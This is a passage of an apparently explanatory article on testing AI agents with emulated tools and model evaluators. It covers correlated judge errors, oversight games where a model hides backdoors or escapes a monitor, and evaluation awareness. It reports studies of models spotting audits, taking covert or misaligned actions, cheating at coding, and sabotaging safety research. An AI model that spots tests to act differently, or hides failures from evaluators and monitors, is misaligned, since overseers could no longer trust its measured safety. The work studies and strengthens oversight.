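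Filtering helped weaker models more. On a set of fairly easy mathematics problems, Gemma2-9B scored 10.3 points below Gemma2-27B before GPT-4o filtered both models' answers and 2.5 points below afterward.

This is fairly direct evidence that improving the evaluator may not be enough, but GPT-4o is an old model, and newer evaluators reason at much greater length. Zhou and colleagues found that the main patterns also held for reasoning models, although longer reasoning helped. Mathematics problems are also unusually hard to check without a reference, and the tester can supply one in cases like the landlord test.

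### Is checking easier than producing?

Even without a reference, checking an answer is often easier than finding one. Discovering that 8,051 is 83 times 97 takes some work, but anyone can check it by multiplying. If the same is true of agents' work, an evaluator can be less capable than the agent and still judge its work well.

*Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues, 2026) provides some of the best evidence for this. Its method, Weaver, combines many imperfect evaluators into one. Llama 3.3 70B wrote 100 answers to each question in four sets of mathematics, science and general-knowledge questions. Weaver then used up to 33 evaluators, none larger than 72 billion parameters, to pick one answer for each question.

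| How the answer was chosen | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| The first answer | 68.4% |
| Unweighted average of ten highly ranked scoring models | 69.1% |
| The most common answer | 72.2% |
| Weaver | 87.7% |
| A perfect evaluator | 91.9% |

OpenAI's o3-mini, a reasoning model, scored 86.7% with a single answer. Weaver also worked with small models. When an 8-billion-parameter model wrote the answers and no evaluator was larger, Weaver scored 70.0%, compared with 57.2% for choosing the most common answer. Evaluators could therefore improve a model's results without being larger than the model.

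The table also shows that a plain average of evaluators was almost useless. The evaluators differed widely in accuracy, so Weaver had to work out how much weight to give each one, with correct labels for only about 1% of the data. It did this from how often they agreed. Write $S_i$ for evaluator $i$'s vote on an answer and $y$ for whether the answer is really correct. If evaluators err independently once $y$ is known, then for any two of them

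$$\Pr(S_i,S_j)=\sum_{y\in\{0,1\}}\Pr(S_i\mid y)\,\Pr(S_j\mid y)\,\Pr(y)$$

Counting the votes gives the left side, and the labelled examples give an estimate of $\Pr(y)$. The unknowns are the evaluators' accuracies, and many pairs give enough equations to estimate them.

The weak point is the assumption that evaluators err independently. Two evaluators that make the same mistakes will also agree often, and the equations will count that agreement as evidence of accuracy. Saad-Falcon and colleagues found that adding evaluators brought diminishing gains, which they attributed to biases the evaluators shared on hard examples.

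Picking the best of 100 answers is also easier than flagging failures. Weaver only has to give one correct answer a higher score than all the wrong ones, while a safety evaluator has to decide whether a particular run is acceptable. When almost all the answers were wrong, as on a set of olympiad problems, Weaver had trouble finding the few correct ones. A safety evaluator similarly has to find a few unsafe runs among thousands of acceptable ones.

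Checking is easiest when the record contains enough to settle the question. For example, multiplying a number's proposed factors shows whether they are correct. A trajectory doesn't contain anything that settles whether the agent took a reasonable risk, so the argument that checking is easier than doing gives little reason to expect an evaluator to have an advantage on that question.

### Agents that try to get past the evaluator

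The errors discussed so far were honest mistakes, but an agent might also try to hide what it has done. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) models this situation as a game between an overseer, called the Guard, and an opponent, called Houdini.

They rated both sides with Elo scores, the system used in chess. If the overseer's score in a particular game is $E_G$ and the opponent's is $E_H$, then

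$$\Pr(\text{overseer wins})=\frac{1}{1+10^{(E_H-E_G)/400}}$$

A player 400 points ahead should win about 91% of the time. Each model has one score as overseer and another as opponent, and both depend on its general ability $g$, for which Engels and colleagues used its Elo rating on Chatbot Arena. They proposed this relationship between general ability and skill at a game:

$$E(g)=\begin{cases}E_1 & g\le g_1\\ E_1+\alpha\,(g-g_1) & g_1<g<g_2\\ E_2 & g\ge g_2\end{cases}$$

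Below $g_1$ the model can't really play, so a little extra ability makes no difference. Between $g_1$ and $g_2$ its skill rises linearly with slope $\alpha$. Above $g_2$ it plays as well as the game allows. Engels and colleagues checked this on a simple counting game with a known winning strategy, and the scores roughly followed this pattern.

An evaluator could have the same two plateaus. A very small model can't follow a bank trajectory, much as the smallest Qwen3 judge was no better than guessing on LLMBar. A model that can always tell whether the agent confirmed the payee can't improve on that question. An upper plateau is harmless if the evaluator's check is perfect, but not if the agent can still learn new ways to hide a failure.

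Engels and colleagues then studied four games that resemble oversight more closely. The last column shows how often they estimate oversight would succeed against an opponent 400 points stronger in general ability.

| Game | What the opponent tries to do | Effect of greater general ability | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | Persuade a judge, against a rival debater | Judges improved, debaters did not | 51.7% |
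| Mafia | Avoid being identified by five other players | Both sides improved, the overseers faster | 13.5% |
| Backdoor code | Hide a flaw in a program from a reviewer | Opponents improved faster than reviewers | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Escape from a monitor in a simulated AI company | Monitors improved, opponents hardly did | 9.4% |

Debate's estimate of 51.7% is close to chance, because a judge that picked a side at random would win half the time. It therefore doesn't show that Debate is much safer than the other three games. Random play almost never wins those games, so their estimates of 9 to 14% reflect some skill.

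Engels and colleagues calculated these figures for a 400-point gap from straight lines fitted to the scores, ignoring any upper plateau, rather than measuring win rates at that gap. They also assumed nested oversight, in which the overseer checks a slightly stronger model, that model checks a stronger one, and so on. Every step has to succeed, so the overall probability is the product of the probabilities at each step, and the table gives the result for the number of steps that makes it highest.

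The slopes are probably more informative about evaluators than the success rates, because a tester can often choose an evaluator from the same generation as the agent, and then there may be no 400-point gap. The result then depends on which side gains more from each new generation. Suppose an overseer gains 0.6 points in a game for every point of general ability, and its opponent gains 0.2. If they start level and both gain 200 points of general ability, the overseer moves 80 points ahead and its chance of winning rises from 50% to 61%. If the slopes were swapped, its chance would fall to 39%.

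In three of the four games, the overseer's performance improved faster with capability than its opponent's. If those trends hold, evaluators that improve in step with agents would do increasingly well against them. The exception is the code-review game, which most resembles inspecting an agent's work. That result is less alarming than it sounds because, although stronger opponents were better at writing backdoors that worked, those backdoors were no more likely to fool the reviewer.

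The games are also simplified in that the opponents were ordinary models told to play a part, and the hidden flaws were often obvious to people. A model that writes a good plan for escaping in a story might not be able to carry it out. And most failures in a test like the landlord one are probably mistakes that the agent makes no effort to hide. The games show that the advantage can shift toward either the evaluator or the agent, depending on the task, but they can't give the true-positive rate for a particular test.

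### Mistakes that models share

An evaluator can also miss a failure because it would have made the same mistake itself. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured how far models' mistakes overlap. Two accurate models will agree on most questions simply because both are usually right, so their measure, CAPA, subtracts the agreement expected by chance:

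$$\kappa_p=\frac{c_{\text{obs}}-c_{\text{exp}}}{1-c_{\text{exp}}}$$

Here $c_{\text{obs}}$ is how often the two models would choose the same option on a multiple-choice test if each chose according to its own probabilities, and $c_{\text{exp}}$ is the agreement expected from two unrelated models with the same accuracy. For two models that are each right 80% of the time on four-option questions, $c_{\text{exp}}$ is about 65%. If they actually agree 80% of the time, $\kappa_p$ is 0.42. A $\kappa_p$ of zero means they agree no more than unrelated models would.

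Goel and colleagues had nine models judge 39 models' written answers to exam questions. The judges saw no reference solutions, and they gave higher scores to models that resembled them. Qwen2.5-72B, for example, accepted 71% of the answers from Qwen2.5-7B and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B. But on a multiple-choice version of the questions, the smaller Qwen model scored 41% and the Llama model 51%.

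Better models tend to resemble the judge more and also to deserve higher scores, so Goel and colleagues controlled for accuracy. Similarity to the judge still correlated with score, at 0.35 to 0.65 depending on the judge. The correlation was generally weaker for larger judges. In the Qwen2.5 family it was 0.60 at 7 billion parameters and 0.42 at 72 billion, but the two Gemma judges showed no such difference.

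A second trend works against that improvement. Across 130 models on a public leaderboard, more accurate models made more similar mistakes. Goel and colleagues compared each model only with models of similar accuracy from other developers, which rules out the simplest explanation, that one model was built from the other. Question difficulty seemed to explain little of the trend. The trend was stronger among models trained to follow instructions, the kind testers normally use.

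Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, found the same trend with a simpler measure, which is how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both get a question wrong. Across 71 models on one leaderboard, pairs agreed 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. Across 349 models on another, they agreed 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance.

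They then estimated how much of this came from what the models had in common. On the larger leaderboard, models from the same developer agreed on errors about 7 points more, and models with the same basic architecture about 8 points more. Even after accounting for these factors, when both models were one standard deviation more accurate than average, agreement on errors was about 5 points higher on the larger leaderboard and 13.5 points higher on the smaller one. Choosing an evaluator from a different company should therefore help, but less so as models improve.

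Some of this overlap may come from the tests rather than from flaws in the models. Kim and colleagues note that their measure treats all wrong answers alike, though some are closer to being right and so more tempting. Mistakes in the answer key would also inflate the overlap, because two models that both gave the true answer would be counted as sharing an error. As models improve, tempting options and faulty keys probably account for more of the remaining errors. Goel and colleagues note that their evidence is correlational, since nobody knows how to make a model less similar to others without also making it worse.

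Kim and colleagues also used one model's answers as the key for marking the others. This inflated the scores of models weaker than the judge, because wrong answers that matched the judge's were marked correct. Stronger models scored too low, because their correct answers were marked wrong on questions the judge had got wrong. An evaluator that falls behind could therefore underrate new agents, and it would also save less human labelling.

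### Why more judges add little

If one evaluator can't keep up, a tester could improve accuracy without a better model by taking a majority vote among several evaluators. If five evaluators are each right 80% of the time and err independently, the majority is right 94% of the time.

Yang and colleagues tested this by asking the same judge several times with some randomness in its answers. On LLMBar, the errors of repeated votes had a correlation of 0.94 to 0.97 for the Qwen3 judges and 0.66 to 0.71 for the MiniMax judges, where 1 would mean that extra votes add nothing.

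To predict how such juries would do, they gave each example its own probability $q$ that the judge gets it right. For a judge with average accuracy $p$ and error correlation $\rho$, $q$ follows a beta distribution:

$$q\sim\mathrm{Beta}\big(ps,\ (1-p)s\big),\qquad s=\frac{1}{\rho}-1$$

When $\rho$ is close to 1, nearly every $q$ is close to 0 or 1, so the judge gets some examples right almost every time and others wrong almost every time. With $p$ = 80% and $\rho$ = 0.7, a majority of five votes is right 80.7% of the time. The correlation removes almost all of the 14-point gain that five independent votes would bring.

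The model fitted the real juries well, with a typical error of 0.8 points on LLMBar, compared with 7.8 points for a prediction that assumed independence. Yang and colleagues also cite Qwen3-1.7B, whose accuracy was 46.3% with one vote, 47.5% with three and 48.2% with five. This example is weak evidence of correlation, because a judge that is right less than half the time wouldn't benefit from independent votes either.

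Using different models helps more than asking one model repeatedly, but less than one might hope. Yang and colleagues' mixed juries also fell short of what independent errors would give. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) estimates how many independent judges a panel is worth. With $n$ judges and an average error correlation of $\rho$, the usual formula is

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

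Nine judges were equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones, which corresponds to a correlation $\rho$ of about 0.39 between judges. At that correlation, the effective number of independent judges, $n_{\text{eff}}$, can't exceed $1/\rho$, or about 2.6, however many are added. In the paper's tests, adding judges beyond five brought almost no benefit.

*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) estimates that ten open models provide as much evidence as 3.51 independent judges, and finds that varying the model family, prompt style or training seed does not eliminate the errors the models share. Treating judges as independent can therefore change a study's conclusion. In one example, ten judges each compared the same 100 pairs of answers. The difference was statistically significant when their 1,000 votes were counted as independent (z = 2.03), but not when each pair was counted as one observation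 (z = 1.52).

Stronger judges don't necessarily remove the overlap in errors. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that the median verdict of three higher-tier language models was the same wrong answer in 82 of 83 cases where the decision model Jev was confidently wrong. Agreement this close may mean that some of the human labels are wrong. The paper also found no jury that was clearly more accurate than its best member on any of seven datasets. A jury may still be useful, since a tester rarely knows in advance which judge is best.

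Debate between judges seems to help more than voting, though the evidence is weak. When Yang and colleagues had Qwen3-4B debate with the much more accurate GLM-5.1, the pair's accuracy rose by 24 points from the first round to the last, reaching 89.7%, but GLM-5.1 alone scored 90.0%. The researchers also didn't record how often the program failed to read a verdict and used a default instead, so these defaults could account for part of the rise.

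### One model in all three roles

The overlap is greatest when the same model is the agent, the emulator and the evaluator. Suppose the real bank rejects any transfer without a payment reference, but the tool description doesn't mention this, and the model treats the reference as optional. The model leaves the reference out as the agent, confirms the transfer as the emulator, and passes the run as the evaluator, even though the real bank would not have paid the landlord.

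If three unrelated models each had a 5% chance of making this mistake, all three would make it in about one in 8,000 cases. If a single model filled all three roles and repeated the mistake in each, the rate would be one in 20. Real cases should fall between the two, because different models share some errors and one model doesn't always respond consistently to different prompts.

Goel and colleagues' results apply to a judge's tendency to favour answers like its own, but not to the emulator. The emulator may matter more because, although a lenient evaluator can still detect an error message, an emulator that shares the agent's mistake won't produce one.

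Tang and colleagues' model learned in a world that it emulated and scored itself, despite shared errors. But a safety tester needs to know how many failures such a system would miss, and a rise in average scores doesn't show that.

Upgrading the model would improve it in all three roles, but its remaining errors would still coincide. Giving the evaluator information that the agent lacks, such as the bank's actual rule about references, directly keeps the evaluator's errors from coinciding with the agent's.

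## Do more capable agents notice that their environment is emulated?

An agent that recognises a test may behave differently in it. If the agent in the landlord test suspects that the bank is fake, it may check the payee more carefully than it would with real money, or less carefully because no real money is at stake. Either way, the measured failure rate would be wrong even if the emulator were faithful and the evaluator accurate.

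Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell a test from real use. Suppose an agent fails on a share $p$ of runs when it takes the situation as real, and on a share $q$ when it suspects a test. Let $a$ be how often it suspects a test during tests, and $a'$ how often it wrongly suspects one in real use. The measured failure rate minus the real one is then

$$[(1-a)p+aq]-[(1-a')p+a'q]=(a-a')(q-p)$$

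With invented figures of $p$ = 5%, $q$ = 1% and $a'$ = 10%, the real failure rate is 4.6%. If the agent suspects 20% of tests, the measured rate is 4.2%, close to the real one. If its successor suspects 90% of tests and is otherwise identical, the measured rate falls to 1.4%, so the successor looks three times as safe even though its real failure rate is still 4.6%.

The error disappears if suspicion doesn't change behaviour, or if the agent is just as suspicious in real use.

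### Asking the model and reading its activations

*Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) distinguishes between recognising a test, saying so and acting on it. System cards, the reports that developers publish about new models, typically measure what models say. According to *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026), a judge model searches the tested model's written reasoning for remarks about being tested. This method misses any suspicion that the tested model doesn't write down.

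Researchers can also ask the model directly, by showing it a transcript and asking whether it comes from a test. Or they can read the model's internal activity with a probe, a simple classifier. To build the usual kind, they run the model on pairs of prompts, one labelled as a test and one as real use. They record the activations $h$, which are the numbers that each layer of the network passes to the next, and take the difference between the two averages:

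$$v=\frac{\bar h_{\text{test}}-\bar h_{\text{real}}}{\lVert \bar h_{\text{test}}-\bar h_{\text{real}}\rVert}$$

A new prompt's score is the average of $h\cdot v$ over its tokens. The usual measure of success for both methods is AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen test scores higher than a randomly chosen real interaction. Random guessing gives 0.5.

A high probe score shows that the activations differ between the two kinds of text, but not that the difference affects what the model does.

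### Does awareness follow a scaling law?

*Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (Chaudhary et al., 2025) reports that evaluation awareness follows a power law in model size, based on probes of 15 models with 0.27 to 70 billion parameters. For each model, Chaudhary and colleagues built a probe at every layer and plotted how far the best probe's AUROC was from 0.5.

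There is little evidence for a law. The text gives no exponent. It names only ten models from the four families in the main analysis, so the 15 may include some of the Qwen models that the analysis left out. Only one of the four families, Gemma 3, has more than two sizes. Larger models also have more layers, so their best layer is more likely to score high by chance. Chaudhary and colleagues excluded Qwen because its results looked anomalous, which they considered consistent with reports that it had been trained on some benchmarks. Their appendix shows that awareness did not rise with size in that family.

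Manek (2026), in *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models*, applied much the same probing method to more sizes within each family. He also asked the models to classify the same 400 questions:

| Model | Probe AUROC | Accuracy when asked |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5, 0.5B | 0.711 | 56.0% |
| Qwen 2.5, 1.5B | 0.791 | 49.2% |
| Qwen 2.5, 3B | 0.792 | 47.5% |
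| Qwen 2.5, 7B | 0.690 | 59.0% |
| Qwen 2.5, 14B | 0.754 | 61.5% |
| Qwen 2.5, 32B | 0.730 | 58.8% |
| Gemma 2, 2B | 0.756 | 77.0% |
| Gemma 2, 9B | 0.660 | 61.0% |
| Gemma 2, 27B | 0.586 | 50.7% |

Qwen 2.5 shows no smooth trend, and Gemma 2 declines on both measures. With 400 questions, the sampling error of each AUROC is roughly 0.025, so the dip at 7 billion parameters and the Gemma decline are probably more than noise. Manek found no sign that the models had memorised the questions.

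*Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (Nayan, Sampath Kumar et al., 2026) tested awareness mainly by asking models. In the study, 37 models from seven families, with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, classified 500 chat transcripts. AUROC rose by only about 0.07 for each tenfold increase in parameters. Instruction tuning added 0.05 to 0.17 within a family. The best model, Qwen3-14B, reached 0.714, compared with 0.819 for people.

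Much of that ability was sensitivity to the prompt's format. On a second set of prompts, where a question laid out like a benchmark could come from either a test or a real user, the best score was 0.622. The instruction-tuned Gemma 2 9B fell from 0.676 to 0.508, which is close to guessing.

These results conflict less than they seem to. Chaudhary's main analysis and Manek's study share no models, and neither team found a steady rise with size on Qwen 2.5, which both tested. Nayan's team also built probes, and the trend they found differed between model families. Among instruction-tuned Gemma 3 models, the best probe's AUROC rose from 0.680 at 1 billion parameters to 0.810 at 12 billion. Among Qwen3 models answering without extended reasoning, the best probe's AUROC was lowest, at 0.684, for the largest model probed. So awareness may grow with size in some families, but no single law covers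 them all. The figure of 0.07 concerns a different quantity, since probe scores and scores from asking the models were not significantly correlated across models (−0.11).

Probe scores probably cannot settle whether more capable agents notice that their environment is emulated. Between the 2-billion- and 9-billion-parameter versions of Gemma 2, AUROC fell in Manek's study but rose in Nayan and colleagues', although both studies used similar probes and questions from the same dataset. For the tuned 9-billion-parameter model, a probe trained directly on labelled questions scored 0.996, while the difference-of-averages method scored 0.707. A low score can therefore result from a crude probe rather than from the model being unaware.

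The later stages of training seem to matter at least as much as size. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes a study of OLMo-3, an open model with published checkpoints. During pre-training, the model almost never mentioned being tested. These mentions rose sharply when it learned from example answers, fell when it learned from preferences between answers, and rose again with reinforcement learning.

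All these experiments used short questions or chat transcripts. None of them shows whether an agent would notice that its tools are emulated.

### Frontier models and simulated audits

The best evidence on emulated tools comes from Petri, in which an auditor model plays both the user and the tools. Researchers measure an audit's realism by showing a judge one transcript from the audit and one from real use, and asking which is more realistic. The realism win rate is the share of comparisons in which the judge picks the audit, and would be 50% if the judge couldn't tell the two apart.

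Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds*, had three Claude models judge audits of themselves, with Opus 4.7 as the auditor each time:

| Model audited and judging | Realism win rate | Stated awareness (score out of 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5 | 66% | 24 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 12% | 13 |
| Opus 4.7 | 3% | 19 |

Haiku, the smallest and oldest model tested, picked the audit as the real conversation more than half the time. Opus 4.7 spotted the audit 97% of the time. In a separate experiment with Sonnet 4.6 as the auditor, the audit passed as real 2% of the time for Opus 4.8 and 1% for GPT-5.5. Frontier models therefore probably do notice that their environment is emulated, although the models compared differ in generation and training as well as size.

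Each model judged different transcripts, but that probably explains little of the gap. In a small test in *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources* (Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger, 2026), the win rate depended heavily on which model judged and hardly at all on which model had been audited. The small set of real transcripts is a bigger worry. It consisted of 20 chatbot conversations with harmful requests or with users in unusual or vulnerable situations. Conversations from that source are mostly short, and in a related test Kissane's team noticed a judge citing an audit's greater length as a clue, so some of the low win rates may reflect length rather than poor emulation. Comparing two transcripts side by side is also easier than becoming suspicious during a task, so the win rate is closer to an upper limit on awareness, and stated awareness is a lower limit.

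Stated awareness did not follow the same order, and it can even be lower in a model that is better at recognizing tests. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk et al., 2026) tested whether models would sabotage AI safety research. With reasoning on, a preview of Claude Opus 4.5 mentioned the possibility of a test in 17.1% of cases, compared with 36.3% for the earlier Sonnet 4.5. But when asked to pick out the sabotage tests, Opus was 2 to 3 points more accurate than Sonnet in some settings. A system card that counted only mentions would have made the newer model look less aware.

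### Does suspicion change behaviour?

Some experiments directly changed a model's awareness of being tested. In a 2025 study by the research group Apollo Research with OpenAI, Schoen and colleagues added or removed reasoning about being tested in the model's chain of thought. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* reports that this changed how often the model took covert actions, which are actions it conceals from the people it works for. Anthropic altered the activations of Claude Sonnet 4.5 to suppress its remarks about being tested. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that this made misaligned actions more likely in some scenarios built to tempt the model.

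Other results are weaker. Knecht and colleagues found that adding or removing such remarks had at most small effects on the answers of open reasoning models. When Kissane and colleagues made coding audits much more realistic, Sonnet 4.5's rate of cheating did not change significantly. They note that behaviour might change only when a model is almost certain that it is or isn't in a test.

Suspecting a test doesn't always make a model behave more safely, either. When Nayan and colleagues pushed the activations of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model towards "test", it complied with harmful requests more often, and when they pushed them towards "real use", it complied less often, with shifts of 7.5 percentage points. In their prompt experiments, models complied less both when told that a grader would assess the answer and when told that the situation was real. Testers therefore can't assume that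 the true failure rate is higher than the measured one.

### Suspicious scenarios and faulty emulation

Souly and colleagues separate two sources of suspicion. Task-driven awareness comes from what the scenario contains, and environment-driven awareness comes from how the emulator simulates it. In the landlord test, an agent might become suspicious because the only two payees are both called Hale. That clue is part of the scenario, so even a perfect emulator would reproduce it. A balance that stays at £1,200 after a transfer is an emulator error of the kind EnvSimBench measured, and a better emulator could avoid it.

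Better emulation can do little about the first source. Kissane and colleagues studied a scenario in which a model learns that it will be shut down and can prevent it. Even with real system prompts and tool definitions, the win rate was near zero. Rewriting the scenario raised it to 15.0%, and adding the real materials as well raised it only to 19.3%. A companion post, *tools to generate realistic prompts help surprisingly little*, found the same limit in long conversations. Individual user messages became harder to tell from real ones, but whole audits did not, because their storyline and harmful subject still looked like a test.

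Agents also have this suspicion in real use. When Kissane's team had Sonnet 4.5 compare real transcripts with one another, it tended to pick the ones with harmful requests as tests. If agents are as suspicious of dramatic situations in real use as they are in tests, $a$ and $a'$ are equal and the measured failure rate is still right. Souly and colleagues make this argument, but it requires tests to contain the same mix of tasks as real use, which tests of rare disasters do not.

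To isolate the second source, Souly's team took ordinary coding tasks from their institute's use of the coding agent Claude Code and had an emulator replay them, with a system prompt and tools modelled on the real product. Most models did worse than chance at picking out the emulated version, and the best, the Opus 4.5 preview, was right 62% of the time. In a similar test by Ahlqvist and colleagues with newer models, no single technique brought the win rate to 20% for Sonnet 4.6 or Opus 4.8. The comparison is rough because the set-ups differ, but it suggests that newer models can spot emulation even in mundane tasks.

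### Do stronger emulators help?

A more capable emulator seems to help somewhat. Kissane's team ran audits on three harmless coding tasks with Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and the Opus audits were more realistic throughout. But in Ahlqvist's experiments, with Sonnet 4.6 as the judge, ordinary audits had a win rate of 10% when Sonnet 4.6 ran them and 12% when Opus 4.7 did. Those two experiments also differed slightly in other ways, but they show no sign of a large gain.

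Letting the same emulator work longer on each message made a clearer difference. In Ahlqvist and colleagues' method, the auditor drafts its next message or tool response, a copy of the model under test criticises the draft, and the auditor revises it. The copy then picks whichever version looks more like real use. With four drafts, each revised twice, the win rate rose from 10% to 26% for Sonnet 4.6, from 2% to 7% for Opus 4.8 and from 1% to 6% for GPT-5.5. The method has not closed the gap with real use, but it may improve along with the agents, because a more perceptive agent is also a more perceptive critic.

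A model can recognize an audit without saying so. A version with eleven rounds cut Opus 4.7's stated awareness from 19 to under 1, but Opus still identified the audit in 89% of comparisons.

Revising the audits to be more realistic also moved them further from the behaviour they were meant to test, especially with GPT-5.5, where the score for following the original scenario fell from 0.88 to 0.73. Anthropic had a related problem with Petri 2.0. Filtering out implausible messages and rewriting the scenarios reduced awareness by a median of 47.3% on Claude models. But some models then took fewer drastic actions on their own initiative, apparently because they missed temptations that had become less obvious, so a fall in misbehaviour after such a change doesn't show that the agent is safer.

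Real material seems to help more than a stronger emulator does. When Kissane's team gave the auditor real system prompts, tool definitions and code, the average win rate on tests for cheating at coding tasks rose from 4.6% to 32.8%. The judge was much less likely to describe these audits as "too clean". It flagged inconsistent tool results slightly more often, probably because the emulator has more to keep consistent in a realistic codebase.

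*Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (Lim and Neo, 2026) began each audit partway through a real coding session. The auditor, DeepSeek V4-Flash, chosen partly for its low cost, then played the user and the tools. The audits had a win rate of 42%, compared with 43% for the real sessions they continued and 29% for audits built from scratch. Across 900 audits, no agent stated outright that it was in a test, and five voiced uncertainty. But the auditor had at most three exchanges with the agent in each audit, so most of what the judge read may have been real, and errors had little time to build up.

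## How can the claim be tested and the errors corrected?

Testers can try each new model as an emulator or evaluator and see whether the results look better. This is weak evidence for the claim because a new flagship usually differs from the last one in size, training text and post-training all at once, and because many emulator errors don't show in the responses. A planned experiment could avoid both problems, and it could also produce evidence against the claim.

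### A test that could refute the claim

For emulators, the experiment needs tools that run real code, such as a test version of the bank in the landlord test. The experimenters record a few thousand calls that agents make to it, along with the stored data before and after each call. Every emulator then answers the same calls with the same prompt and the same limit on reasoning.

The emulators should include at least five sizes from one family, trained on the same text in the same way, to isolate the effect of scale. With fewer sizes, one outlier, like the 27-billion-parameter Qwen in EnvSimBench, can obscure the trend. The emulators should also include three or more successive releases from at least two developers, to show what testers get when they upgrade.

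Experimenters have to choose the metric before they see any results, because the choice can decide the outcome. In EnvSimBench, increasing model size improved visible responses far more than hidden state. The main score should therefore be the share of calls after which the hidden state is correct, with a published list of fields, such as timestamps, where any plausible value counts as correct. A second score, for individual changes, would show gradual progress that an all-or-nothing score misses. The test also has to be large. EnvSimBench's main test had 400 calls, but detecting a fall in the error rate from 10% to 8% would take about 3,200 per emulator if each emulator answered different calls, and probably fewer if they all answered the same ones.

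Finally, the experimenters set aside the largest model and the newest release, fit a curve to the rest, and publish a forecast with a margin of error before running the models they set aside. If the test is large enough to detect a useful improvement and the largest model shows none, the claim that scale improves emulation has failed for these tools. If the largest model improves but its result falls outside the margin, the result is consistent with that claim but not with the fitted scaling law.

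Evaluators need a different design, because they can improve in absolute terms and still fall behind the agents. The experimenters can run old and new evaluators on old and new agents, with people labelling the runs without seeing the verdicts. Here are some invented results, showing how many of 100 unsafe runs each evaluator catches at the same false-positive rate:

| | Last year's agent | This year's agent |
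|---|---|---|
| Last year's evaluator | 80 | 55 |
| This year's evaluator | 90 | 70 |

Comparing only last year's pair with this year's would show a fall from 80 to 70 and hide the new evaluator's improvement on both agents.

Existing studies each have some of these elements. EnvSimBench scores hidden state against real code, but it covers only four model sizes, and the largest isn't quite comparable with the rest. *From Word to World* replays whole runs, but its comparison across model sizes stops at 7 billion parameters and measures single steps. Qwen-AgentWorld covers two sizes and uses a judge model to score the responses. The comparison of Qwen3 and MiniMax judges covers four sizes and four releases, but it uses chat answers instead of agents' runs. None of the four studies tested a forecast on a held-out model.

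### Checking an emulator against the real tool

Testers can check the emulator they already use without waiting for such an experiment. If the tool has runnable code, they can compare the emulator with the real tool call by call, as EnvSimBench does, and find silent errors in the stored data. But this only works for tools that testers can run, which least need emulating. It also tests only the calls on the tester's list, and a new agent may make others. And if each call starts from correct data, the comparison can't show how errors build up over a run.

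Replaying an agent's actions in a real test account checks whole runs and exposes an emulator that is consistently wrong. However, the replayed agent can't adapt to differences between the emulator and the real account. If the emulator called a payee "J. Hale Lettings" and the real account lists "Hale Lettings Ltd", the replay fails, although a live agent would have used the right name. Replay also can't show how the agent would have reacted to a real response that the emulator never gave, such as a fraud warning. Some actions are too dangerous to replay on a live system, so safety testers need a test account or a sandbox.

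As a last check, people can read the runs that the evaluator flags. They can dismiss false alarms and notice some cases where the emulator caused the failure, such as an agent paying twice because the emulator never updated the balance. But they can't see errors that left no trace in the responses, or failures in runs that the evaluator didn't flag. The evaluator from the rarity calculation catches 85% of failures and wrongly flags 10% of sound runs. If 1% of 10,000 runs are failures, it leaves 15 failures among 8,925 unflagged runs, so a person would have to read about 600 of those, on average, to find one failure.

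### Correcting the failure rate

If the evaluator's error rates are known, a tester can correct the measured failure rate without finding every failure. Let $\pi$ be the true failure rate, $t$ the true-positive rate and $f$ the false-positive rate. The share of runs flagged is $\pi t+(1-\pi)f$, and solving for $\pi$ gives

$$\pi=\frac{\text{flagged rate}-f}{t-f}$$

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to language models. If $t$ = 85%, $f$ = 10% and the evaluator flags 28% of runs, the estimated true failure rate is (28 − 10)/(85 − 10), or 24%.

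The correction is much more sensitive to errors in the false-positive rate when failures are rare. If the evaluator flags 10.75% of runs, the formula gives a failure rate of 1%. But if the false-positive rate is really 9%, the failure rate is 2.3%, and if it is 11%, the result is below zero. A one-point error in the true-positive rate would barely change the result.

Testers estimate $t$ and $f$ by having people label some runs, so both have sampling errors. For $n$ runs judged by the evaluator, plus $m_1$ unsafe and $m_0$ sound runs that people have labelled, the variance of the corrected rate is approximately

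$$\frac{1}{(t-f)^2}\left[\frac{q(1-q)}{n}+\frac{(1-\pi)^2f(1-f)}{m_0}+\frac{\pi^2t(1-t)}{m_1}\right]$$

where $q$ is the flagged rate. At a 1% failure rate, getting the standard error down to half a point takes about 6,300 labelled sound runs, even if the evaluator judges an unlimited number of others. People could reach the same precision without any evaluator by labelling about 400 runs chosen at random.

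The correction does better when failures are common. Lee and colleagues compare it with using the same human labels alone, for an evaluator that is equally accurate on sound and unsafe runs. At 90% accuracy, with unlimited runs to judge and plenty of labels, the correction does better than the labels alone only if the failure rate is between about 17% and 83%. They also tested it on chatbot comparisons judged by GPT-4.1-mini. It reduced the bias in the estimated win rates of all six chatbots, but the 95% confidence intervals were 18 to 27 percentage points wide.

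### Keeping the error rates within bounds

Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, try to get more out of a small number of labels. Instead of estimating the error rates first and then plugging them into the formula, they estimate $\pi$, $t$ and $f$ together, by finding the values that make all the data most probable. They maximise

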